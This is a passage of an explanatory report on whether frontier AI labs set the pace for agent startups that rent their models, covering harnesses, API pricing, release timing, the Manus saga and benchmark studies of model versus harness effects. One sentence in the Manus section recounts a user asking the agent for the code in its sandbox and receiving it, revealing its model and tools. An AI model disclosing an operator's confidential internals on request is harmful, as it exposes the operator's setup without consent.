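# Do frontier AI labs set the pace for agent startups that run on their models?

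## What does an agent startup rent from a frontier lab, and why might that give the lab control?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and acting on the results. Many of the first widely used agents came from agent startups, young companies whose product is an agent. Many of these startups rented the language model inside their product from a frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those labs also sell their own agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a startup's supplier is often its competitor. The supplier can also restrict access to its models. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) recounts how Anthropic restricted the coding startup Windsurf's access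 to Claude models while OpenAI was moving to buy Windsurf. Whether this reliance lets the labs decide when agents arrive, how able they are and on what terms people use them depends first on what the startup is renting.

### One task, step by step

A language model only receives and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the harness. It includes the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and interface that make a model into an agent. Anthropic writes in its documentation that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

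*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's limited window of text; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The list does not require a particular model. The loop is not a trade secret, since *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same broad cycle in Claude Code, Codex and the independent agent OpenClaw.

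The harness reaches the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from a customer's software and meters them in tokens, small units of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) works through a small request asking Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. A startup's coding agent would go through much the same steps, with the startup's harness in place of OpenAI's.

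| Step | What happens | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, the limits on what the agent may touch, the working folder and the user's request | Startup's or user's |
| 2 | The server turns the prompt into tokens and runs the model, which returns a request for a command that prints the README | Lab's |
| 3 | The harness runs the command and collects the file's text | Startup's or user's |
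| 4 | The harness adds the command and its result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back | Startup's or user's |
| 5 | The model returns the next request, for example an edit to the file | Lab's |
| 6 | The harness makes the edit, and the cycle repeats as often as the task needs | Startup's or user's |
| 7 | The model returns a closing message with no tool request in it | Lab's |
| 8 | The harness shows the message and waits for the user | Startup's or user's |

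The startup rents inference, meaning the lab runs the model for it in steps 2, 5 and 7. The startup never receives a copy of the model. If the lab's server rejects the request at step 2, the harness still has the file, the tools and the user's instructions, but it has no model to produce the next action.

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the customer's software runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers can run web search and code execution. Anthropic also publishes formats for common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. A startup that invents its own format for the same job therefore gets less reliable tool calls. In a Codex conversation, according to Bolin, OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning and the compressed summary of a long session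 before returning them. The harness can send both back to OpenAI's server, but presumably could not pass them to another company's model.

Sending the whole conversation back each time drives the bill. Text that enters in round 3 costs money again in every later round. Caching softens this: a server that has already processed the start of a prompt can reuse that work, and the lab charges less for those tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, give the price of one round on Anthropic's models as a sum:

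cost = fresh input × input price + output × output price + text written to the cache × writing price + text read from the cache × reading price

OpenAI does not charge separately for writing to the cache. At the time of the study, its GPT-5 model cost $1.25 per million fresh input tokens, $0.125 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A hypothetical round late in a task, with 60,000 cached tokens, 2,000 fresh ones and 400 tokens of output, would cost 1.4 cents, over half of it for the cached tokens.

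Bai and colleagues also traced a repair to Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 running inside an open harness called OpenHands. The agent planned in the first round, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault in round 10, ran tests in round 23, and summarized the fix in round 31, the last. Output was the largest cost in rounds of planning and writing, and fresh input was the largest in rounds of reading and testing. Across all 500 tasks in the study, however, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase. Agentic coding used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

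A startup that charges a fixed subscription therefore carries a cost that is hard to forecast. The supplier sets the price per token, but the startup has some control over how many tokens it uses. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. Crude attempts to save tokens can backfire. In another result the paper cites, removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information.

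### Ways to reach a model

The labs do not release the parameters of their closed models, so a startup has to use them on someone else's servers. With direct access, the startup buys capacity from the lab itself and builds the model into the product it offers users.

A startup can buy access to a lab's model through a cloud company. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts; the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The fee was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, by the calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic still controls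 pricing under the arrangement described in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026). The contracts determine whether a startup that has lost direct access may continue through a cloud account.

Under bring-your-own-key, a startup's user supplies a personal API key and pays the lab. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers this option. The product is now called Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Requests still pass through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt, according to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*. The option covers all Claude models on Anthropic's API but only OpenAI's standard, non-reasoning chat models, and it does not cover tab completion, which suggests a developer's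 next edit. Customers on team plans pay Cursor $0.25 per million tokens on most outside models, on top of what they pay the lab. IDC judged that personal keys preserve access to supported models but do not replace the selection, routing and billing that Cursor otherwise handles.

Some users paid less for model access by using the flat-rate subscriptions that labs sell to individuals. Schmalbach (2026), in *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried*, a critical post on a developer's personal blog, reports that Anthropic stopped covering outside harnesses such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions in April 2026. Users of those harnesses now pay API-style rates, while the subscription still covers interactive work in Claude Code.

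Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on owned or rented machines, so the developer cannot switch off a copy that a startup already holds. The startup pays for computing instead of a lab's tokens, and may have to accept a weaker model. It still relies on the developer for the next version, which may come late or never.

### Three senses of pace

"Setting the pace" can mean determining when a kind of agent first reaches users, how capable it is, or how widely and on what terms people use it. A lab may control one of these and not the others.

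Suppose a startup's founders notice that current models can just about do bookkeeping, and they release a bookkeeping agent six months before any lab does. The startup has determined when the first such agent becomes available. If the agent gets half its accounts wrong until the lab's next model comes out, the lab has determined how well the agent works, without doing anything to this startup in particular. If the lab then launches its own bookkeeping agent at a flat monthly price below what the startup pays for tokens, far fewer people will use the startup's agent, even though it came first and works as well as before.

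Only some of these forms of control require a lab to single out a startup. A better model helps every customer who can buy it, but to delay one startup's access or set a price specifically for it, the lab must decide to do so and have a reason.

### The argument for lab control

IDC describes access to models as having become "a competitive instrument". Spelled out, the reasoning behind that kind of claim runs as follows.

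1. The startups' agents ran on the labs' models.
2. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model.
3. A lab can withhold its model from a startup.
4. No substitute is close enough to take its place.
5. The lab gains by withholding it.
6. So the lab sets the pace.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the product. It is false for a startup that trained its own model or built on an open-weight one from the beginning. It is true but weak for a startup that spreads its work over many suppliers. In August 2026 Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of the product's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Truell had a motive to make the number sound small, and that 5 percent could still include the hardest jobs.

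One could test premise 2 by running the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness, then comparing the spread in results. If changing the harness matters as much as changing the model, the premise is false. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) leans toward that conclusion. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and argues that the harness determines what the agent can perceive, how it acts and how anyone checks its work. Even if that is right, the model could still limit how well the agent can perform. The 2.5-fold difference between harnesses doesn't settle the question because it is a difference in cost, not success.

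Premise 3 is trivially true in a technical sense, because a lab's server can reject a startup's key. It fails if a contract guarantees supply, if a court or regulator compels it, or if the startup can buy the same model from a cloud company that the lab cannot or will not stop. But a lab can also withhold access partially, by rationing capacity, holding back its newest model for a few months or raising the price. A startup with a secure contract for the current model may have no right to the next one.

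Premise 4 is about lag, the time by which the best available substitute trails the model that a startup has lost or cannot get. If a rival lab's model does the startup's work equally well, the lag is zero and the premise is false. Startups can switch models. Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls it model-agnostic for that reason. Bai and colleagues ran eight models from five developers in one harness. But a model that runs in a harness doesn't necessarily run well there. Codex carries separate instructions for particular models, and Claude is trained on Anthropic's own tool formats, so a startup that has adopted those formats could lose the benefit of that training by switching. How much lag a startup can bear also depends on who its users are and how easily they can leave.

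Premise 5 requires the lab to have a motive, because refusing a startup means giving up its payments. The lab may want to win the startup's users for its own agent, or to keep its outputs away from a rival that could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reason to want the users. Over half of its customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use its own applications alongside its developer platform, up from roughly 30 percent at the end of 2025, IT之家 reported. Anthropic may also lose little revenue by refusing a startup, because it can sell that computing capacity to somebody else. It has long had more demand from customers than capacity to meet it, according to the prospectus as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The premise is false if the lost income and the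 alarm among other customers outweigh what the lab gains.

The five premises don't guarantee the conclusion. They could all be true of one lab and one startup while other startups, using other models, continue to develop the same kind of agent at the same speed. But the first two premises may be enough if the conclusion is only about agents' ability. If agents improve mainly when models improve, the labs' release dates determine how good agents are, even if no lab ever refuses a customer.

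### The argument against

The opposing view is that labs cannot dictate to startups because they compete for startups' business. If a lab refuses to serve a startup or overcharges it, the startup switches to a rival's model and keeps selling its agent to the same users. It can also route each request to whichever model is best or cheapest that week, and use competing offers to negotiate when contracts come up for renewal. On this view, labs do improve agents by improving models, but they do so because they would lose business to each other if they slowed down.

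Weber and Renbarger, in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025), counted Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as contenders in a wide-open market. A study by the investor Mary Meeker's firm went further and said that general-purpose models "look like commodity businesses with venture-scale burn" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, 2025). A commodity is a good that buyers can get from any seller on about the same terms. One lab could have pulled ahead since 2025, but IDC still saw no decisive leader in agentic coding in September 2026. IDC also thought that products offering a choice of models had a value of their own, but were exposed to changes in access and pricing.

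Anthropic's revenue gives this view some support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of the company's revenue came through its API, or through other companies that used its models within their own products. Reuters found that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025 came from customers who pay by use, and that the company relies on a small group of customers. Pay-by-use customers include banks and retailers as well as agent startups, so these figures overstate what Anthropic would lose by squeezing startups alone. But other customers would also notice if a lab cut a startup off. Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure", and a lab that loses that kind of trust gives every other customer a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

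Competition among labs protects a startup only under certain conditions. Rival models have to perform about as well on the startup's own tasks, which a general ranking does not measure. The startup has to switch models before its users leave. The labs have to want the extra customer, which is doubtful while they are short of computing capacity. Finally, the labs must not all turn the startup away at once, which could happen without coordination. If one lab bought the startup, each of the others would have its own reason to stop supplying it.

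## Which startups shipped agents before the labs did, and on whose models?

Startups and independent developers released the first coding agents and the first general-purpose agents that drew a large audience. The labs were earlier to release agents that operate a computer through its screen. Nearly all the early startup products ran on a lab's model. The table lists each product by its first release outside the company or project that made it, often a preview.

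| Product and maker | First release | Form of release | Model | Gap to nearest lab equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT (Toran Bruce Richards) | 30 March 2023 | Open-source code | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, through the user's own API key | Operator, 22 months later |
| Devin (Cognition) | 12 March 2024 | Early access with a waitlist; general release 10 December 2024 | Not named at launch | Claude Code, 11 months later |
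| Computer use (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | Public beta for developers | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lab product |
| Windsurf (Codeium) | 13 November 2024 | General release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Codeium's own models | Claude Code, 3 months later |
| Cursor's agent mode (Anysphere) | November 2024 | Early version inside a released product | Chiefly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Code, 3 months later |
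| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Research preview for US subscribers to the $200 plan | Computer-Using Agent, built on GPT-4o | Lab product |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | Limited research preview; general release 22 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lab product |
| Manus (Butterfly Effect) | 6 March 2025 | Invitation-only beta | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned Qwen models | ChatGPT agent, 4 months later |
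| Codex (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 on the command line; 16 May 2025 in the cloud | Open-source tool; research preview | o4-mini by default; codex-1, a version of o3, in the cloud | Lab product |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Release to paying subscribers | A new model that OpenAI did not name | Lab product |
| OpenClaw (Peter Steinberger) | November 2025 | Open-source code | The user's choice; the project recommended Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Cowork, about 2 months later |

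Auto-GPT and OpenClaw were one-person projects when they appeared. Richards ran a small video-game company, which did not raise its $12 million to develop Auto-GPT until October 2023. Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw as Clawdbot. Both are included here because they depended on the labs' models as startups do, although users, not the makers, paid the labs.

### What "first" can mean

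Auto-GPT, a program that pursues a goal by itself, came out 22 months before OpenAI's Operator, but it counts as an earlier agent only if agents don't have to complete ordinary jobs reliably. A user gave it a goal and up to five sub-goals, and it called GPT-4 repeatedly to break the goal into tasks, search the web and save files. It often got stuck in a loop, repeating a subtask because it had lost track of what it had already done. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input, so 50 steps with 6,000 tokens of input each would have cost $9 before counting output. A week before Auto-GPT appeared, OpenAI had announced plugins for ChatGPT, including a web browser and a tool for running code, though a person still had to direct the conversation.

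Devin has a better claim to have shipped before the labs' agents. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with a command line, a code editor and a browser inside an isolated computer. Given a link to a bug report, it set up the project, reproduced the fault, wrote a fix and tested it. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86 percent of those problems, compared with 1.96 percent for the best earlier unaided system and 4.80 percent for the best one told which files to edit.

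Those were the company's own results, and most people who read them could only join a waitlist. After the general release, the research company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks of its own, and Devin completed three. Devin preceded Claude Code's first release by eleven months counting from the waitlist, or eleven weeks counting from Devin's general release. Between the two products' general releases, the gap was a little over five months. Devin was first by all three measures, so for coding agents the definition of "shipped" affects only the size of the lead.

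Who first shipped an agent that controls a screen depends on what counts as shipping. Adept, a startup that trained its own model, demonstrated a browser agent in September 2022 but never released it to the general public. Anthropic's computer use let any paying developer send Claude screenshots and get back mouse movements and keystrokes, but the developer had to build the rest of the agent. OpenAI's Operator was a finished consumer product, but at a price few consumers would pay. The labs probably had an advantage here that they did not have in coding, because a model needs training to read a screenshot and locate a button, and a startup can't easily supply that skill with software around the model.

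Whether Manus shipped before the labs depends on whether combining existing features counts. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* credits it as the first consumer agent to put browser control, deep research (a long web search that ends in a written report) and outside integrations into one product. Anthropic had already shipped browser control, and Google and OpenAI had released research agents in December 2024 and February 2025 respectively. Manus was therefore not the first to offer any of the parts, but it combined them about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which merged Operator with OpenAI's own deep research tool.

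### Manus, from launch to independence

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. Its first successful product, Monica, was a browser extension that offered several companies' language models through one interface. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to buy Monica for $30 million in early 2024, but Xiao refused, according to ChinaTalk's *Manus*. Butterfly Effect began work on Manus, inspired by Cursor, in October 2024 and opened it to invited users on 6 March 2025.

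The launch video showed Manus screening résumés and analysing stocks, and drew more than a million views within twenty hours. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) describes another example, in which a user asked for an analysis of Tesla's shares and Manus built an interactive dashboard and published it at a public web address. The company also claimed a higher score than OpenAI's deep research on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for agents. Outsiders could not check the claim at the time, and the scale on the company's chart started at 30 percent, which made the lead look bigger.

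The video mentioned "several distinct models" without naming them. Within days, a user asked Manus for the code running in its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it worked, and got it. The code pointed to Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for controlling a web browser. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, then confirmed that Manus used the original version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside several Qwen models, open-weight models from Alibaba that his team had trained further, and said the team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to The Decoder, he also said that users deal only with an executor agent, while separate agents plan the work and supply knowledge, which reduces the amount of text each agent has to handle.

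Early testers were mostly enthusiastic, and some compared Manus with DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap, capable model had startled American companies two months earlier. Resellers reportedly asked as much as 100,000 yuan, about $13,800, for an invitation code. But the company had built its servers for demonstrations, as its product head Zhang Tao admitted, and they could not handle the demand. Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Manus was slow, made factual mistakes and sometimes crashed before finishing. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who tried it, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected that the company hoped being first would attract investors.

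The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025 that valued the company at about $500 million. The US Treasury then looked into whether the deal broke new limits on investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the limits did not apply, partly because Manus rented a lab's models instead of training its own foundation models.

Manus's reliance on Claude also limited where it could be sold. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the company aimed the product at foreign customers from the beginning. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore, relocated about 40 of its roughly 120 staff in China and laid off the rest. It also dropped a Chinese version planned with Alibaba's Qwen team. Asplund puts Manus's annualized revenue at $90 million by August 2025, and the company announced in December that it had passed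 $100 million.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it would buy Manus. Fortune (2025) reported a price of more than $2 billion. Meta said it would expand the service. Xiao was to become a vice-president at Meta.

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce began reviewing whether the sale of Manus to Meta complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and foreign investment. By March the authorities had reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). A commerce ministry spokesman said that the government supported companies' cross-border business so long as it followed Chinese law, according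 to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Meta had already closed the deal, so the two companies had to separate. In June Meta shut Manus's employees out of its internal data systems and barred its own staff from using Manus for work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off*. In August some users lost access for a time and had to back up and restore their data. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, with its founders in charge.

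Manus's investors are now largely Chinese. In July Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026). Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that on 8 October the company said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent joining as an existing investor. Manus did not disclose a valuation, but press reports, including Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026), put it at $4 billion, which would be twice what Meta agreed to pay. Two co-founders whom China had reportedly kept from travelling appeared at a Manus event in Singapore in September.

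At that event the company presented Manus 2.0, which has a new version of its harness, called Cascade. In one test configuration, Cascade used 23.2 percent fewer tokens than the previous system and cost 32 percent less to run, according to 吕 (2026) in *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Manus warned that these were not average results. The company is also hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Manus gave up that market in 2025, and Claude is still unavailable there.

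A government caused the worst interruption in Manus's history by objecting to the company's buyer. Manus's main model supplier had a less visible effect, determining which country's customers the company could serve.

### Did new models set the dates?

If labs set the timing of agents through their model releases, startups' agents should launch soon after the models they run on, and most did.

| Release | Model used | Model's release | Interval |
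|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT, 30 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 16 days |
| Windsurf, 13 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the upgraded version | 22 October 2024 | 22 days |
| Cursor's agent mode, late November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the upgraded version | 22 October 2024 | About a month |
| Devin's general release, 10 December 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Cognition later said | 22 October 2024 | 49 days |
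| Manus, 6 March 2025 | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 259 days |
| OpenClaw's rise to popularity, late January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, for users who followed the project's advice | 24 November 2025 | About two months |

In late 2024, three coding agents became available within seven weeks of a large upgrade to Anthropic's Claude. By Anthropic's figures, the upgrade raised Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark Cognition had used, from 33.4 to 49 percent.

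But labs release models so often that almost any product launch will fall close to a model release. Between June 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, the upgraded Sonnet, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A product launched on a random day in that period would have come, on average, about four weeks after the latest of these. Windsurf, Cursor's agent and Devin came three, five and seven weeks after the upgraded Sonnet, which is no closer than chance would predict. Codeium also could not have built a whole code editor in the 22 days between that release and Windsurf's launch, so it must have started work because of earlier models or in the hope of better ones.

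Founders' accounts of their failures are more informative than the dates. StackBlitz, which makes a browser-based coding environment, tried in early 2024 to build a product that would write whole applications from a description. Its chief executive, Eric Simons, told the Latent Space podcast that the team shelved the idea because the models of the time didn't write good enough code, then returned to it after seeing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The product, Bolt.new, came out in October 2024. This is close to an experiment, since the same team tried the same idea with two generations of model and only the second attempt worked. However, Simons was speaking in hindsight, and a company that runs on Claude has some reason to praise it.

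In October 2024, Cursor co-founder Arvid Lunnemark said on Lex Fridman's podcast that agents were not yet very useful for many things but were getting close. Cursor released its agent mode the following month.

Manus is the main case on the other side. When Manus launched, its model had been on sale for eight and a half months, and Anthropic or any developer with an API key could have built the same product sooner. Ji explained on X that only the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet existed when the team began. It had no training in long chains of reasoning, so the team needed many auxiliary models to compensate. Better models were available by launch day, but the company had not yet moved to them. The team spent the five months from October 2024 to March 2025 designing the product and building the software around the model. The labs appear to have missed an opportunity during the about eight months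 when nobody shipped a comparable product.

Three weeks after Devin first appeared, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, an open-source harness that resolved about 12 percent of the full SWE-bench benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. A model capable of roughly Devin's result had therefore been available for four months before Devin, without software that made good use of it.

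Steinberger has told interviewers that he had the idea of a personal assistant in spring 2025 but put it aside because he expected the labs to build one. By November they hadn't, so he built OpenClaw. By his account, the delay came from his expectation about the labs, not from a technical obstacle.

These cases suggest that a given kind of agent can't work until a lab releases a good enough model, and that a startup often determines how long people then wait for the agent. The wait for coding agents was short because several companies had products ready and were watching for a model that could run them. People waited most of a year for a general-purpose agent. Auto-GPT was first and millions of people heard of it, but few could use it for anything because it shipped before the model was good enough.

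In July 2025 Ji wrote that an earlier startup of his had trained its own language models, which became irrelevant almost overnight when GPT-3 and similar models arrived. With Manus he chose to work on what goes into the model's context instead, so that the product would improve with each new model. He saw this dependence on other companies' models as an advantage, and it probably was for a company with $75 million and no foundation model of its own.

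The labs release agents much closer in time to the models that run them. Anthropic released computer use on the same day as the upgraded Sonnet, and Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI introduced Operator, the cloud version of Codex and ChatGPT agent each with a model trained for it. A lab can test its agent on a model months before outside customers can use that model, so the interval in the second table can be zero for a lab. Yet Anthropic's customers shipped coding agents before Anthropic did, even though Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet before they did.

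### Did the labs build agents in response?

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, began the prototype at Anthropic in September 2024, before Windsurf or Cursor's agent mode was public. Anthropic's staff used it for months before outsiders could, so its later release doesn't show that Anthropic copied those two products. Devin was already known when Cherny began and may have had some influence.

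ChatGPT agent is a better candidate, because it combined the same parts as Manus and launched four months later. At the launch, OpenAI said it had joined Operator and deep research because people were asking Operator to do things that were better suited to deep research. A company is unlikely to credit a rival in its own announcement, but the explanation is plausible, and OpenAI owned both parts before Manus existed. Anthropic similarly said it built Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because people were using Claude Code for things other than code.

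Whether Cowork or OpenClaw came first also depends on whether one counts publication or popularity. OpenClaw had been public since November 2025 but became famous only in late January 2026. Anthropic released Cowork as a preview between those dates, on 12 January, so neither can have copied the other's success.

Purchases and hiring are clearer evidence that startups influenced the larger companies. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf in 2025 while selling its own agent, Codex. In February 2026 it hired Steinberger to work on the next generation of personal agents, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus. Both companies had their own models and far more computing power, but still concluded that outsiders had made something worth paying for.

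By September 2026, large companies sometimes shipped first. That month Meta released Muse, a personal agent that sends email, shops and books travel, and it became one of the most popular apps in the United States and Canada. Manus launched Cue less than three weeks later, too soon to have built it in response. Cue lets users create personal agents that have their own email addresses, phone numbers and wallets. 吕 attributes this to a change in the market: in early 2025 a startup could compete by getting a model to do things at all, but the largest companies now put agents directly into apps that people already use.

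## How much of an agent's ability comes from the model, and how much from the startup's software?

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that runs the model, so one score can't show how much each contributed. Researchers separate the two by changing one at a time. Testing different models in the same harness imitates a startup putting a lab's new release into its existing product. To imitate startups that rent the same model and compete on software, researchers keep the model and change the harness. The argument that labs set the pace holds only if changing the model affects scores much more than changing the harness does.

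### Reading both effects from one table

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table shows four of the paper's scores on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. Each score is the percentage of 63 tasks that were solved. PI is a minimal harness with four tools. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

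| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | −7.9 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | +30.2 |
| PI minus OpenHands | −27.0 | +11.1 | |

The last column shows the effect of changing the model, and the bottom row shows the effect of changing the harness. On average Astra leads Claude by 11.1 points, and OpenHands leads PI by 7.9. But those averages hide what happened, because moving from OpenHands to PI cost Claude 27 points and gained Astra 11. The interaction is the difference between those two changes:

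11.1 − (−27.0) = 38.1 points

The interaction between model and harness is larger here than the average effect of either, so it would be meaningless to say that the model supplies, for example, 60 percent of these agents' ability. Such shares would make sense if the interaction were zero, because the two contributions could then be added together.

Part of the cause is that PI's command line has no default time limit, so if a model starts a program that never finishes, PI waits until the task's deadline. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended that way. Astra sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, which presumably helps it there.

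Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. If the four scores are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. But Li and colleagues singled out this contrast because the reversal was so clear, and most pairs in their data differ less.

Their full grid gives more support to the idea that models dominate, at least on hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was 43 to 54 points, while the gap between the best and worst of the four harnesses for the same model was 6 to 27 points. On TUA-Bench, which covers more general terminal use and gives partial credit, the gaps were about equal, at 4 to 15 points between models and 5 to 14 between harnesses.

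### Comparing a new harness with a second run

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the harness, the software around the model, with the effect of rerunning the same setup. It tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the result of 13 percent of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent.

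Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of those 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The weakest model, a small version of Qwen, solved between 10 and 15. A startup could not have closed that gap by rewriting its harness. The gap between neighbouring frontier models is much smaller. Claude Opus 5, the previous version, solved 35 or 36 in Claude Code.

In 2024, mini-SWE-agent's ancestor, SWE-agent, gave GPT-4 Turbo specially designed commands for searching and editing files, and its makers credited that design for much of its performance. Two years later, mini-SWE-agent did as well as Claude Code with a strong model, using only a bare command line. Liu and Han also tried a year-old release of Claude Code with Opus 5, and it scored within one task of the current version. They cite another study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain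 with the same model, while token use nearly doubled.

Weaker models seem to need more help from the harness, the software that surrounds the model. Li and colleagues cite direct evidence of this from a benchmark called Harness-Bench. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 Mini completed 28.1 percent of a set of simulated household tasks with the sparsest of three harnesses and 68.3 percent with the richest. If models continue to improve, each new release may make some of a startup's earlier engineering unnecessary.

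Some combinations of harness and model are still much better or worse than others. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of 445 tasks, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when an answer reaches the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A startup that adds a new model to its product therefore can't assume that its existing harness will work well with that model.

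These tests could also miss small real advantages. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Even 445 tasks can't reliably show a difference below 5 points. This makes vendors' claims hard to judge. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, advertises that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code, but an unchanged agent's scores can vary by as much as 6 points across ten runs.

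### Where leaderboards show larger harness effects

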